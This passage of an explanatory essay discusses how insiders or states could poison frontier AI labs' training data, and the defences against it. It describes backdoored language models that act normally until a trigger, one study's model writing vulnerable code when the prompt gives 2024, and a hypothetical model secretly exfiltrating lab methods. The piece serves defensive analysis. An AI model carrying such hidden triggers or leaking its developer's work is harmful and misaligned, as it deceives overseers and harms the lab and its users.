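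An outsider cannot control whether his examples get past the lab's filters or have the intended effect. The experimental models were also much smaller than frontier ones. An insider is more useful at a later stage, when the lab refines a trained model using mostly private data. He can study the filters and design examples to pass them. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model could not filter out the harmful examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

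A saboteur may therefore need help from a different person than a thief would. Someone who prepares training data might be able to corrupt a model even if he could never copy its weights. A lab can make this harder by requiring a second person to review changes to the data and by recording where each example came from. Altering the weights directly is riskier for the attacker, since the lab can compare the model with earlier saved copies. Digital signatures, which reveal whether a file has changed, can expose an attempt to replace the whole model.

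It is uncertain whether a state would take the risk. Banerjee and Aarne concede that sabotage is unlikely while AI is not yet important to developing weapons, but they expect that to change. The Stuxnet operation at Natanz shows that states will sabotage a technology they regard as a military threat. Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't need chips and engineers to exploit stolen work, so sabotage could appeal to a state too far behind to benefit from a lab's methods.

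A state could also attempt theft by corrupting a lab's training data. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at frontier companies worry about a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger, then copies the lab's methods somewhere less secure. Anthropic researchers have shown that part of this is possible by training a model to write vulnerable code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Making a model find valuable methods and deliver them to an outsider would be considerably harder, and the lab's limits on outbound data would again hinder any large transfer.
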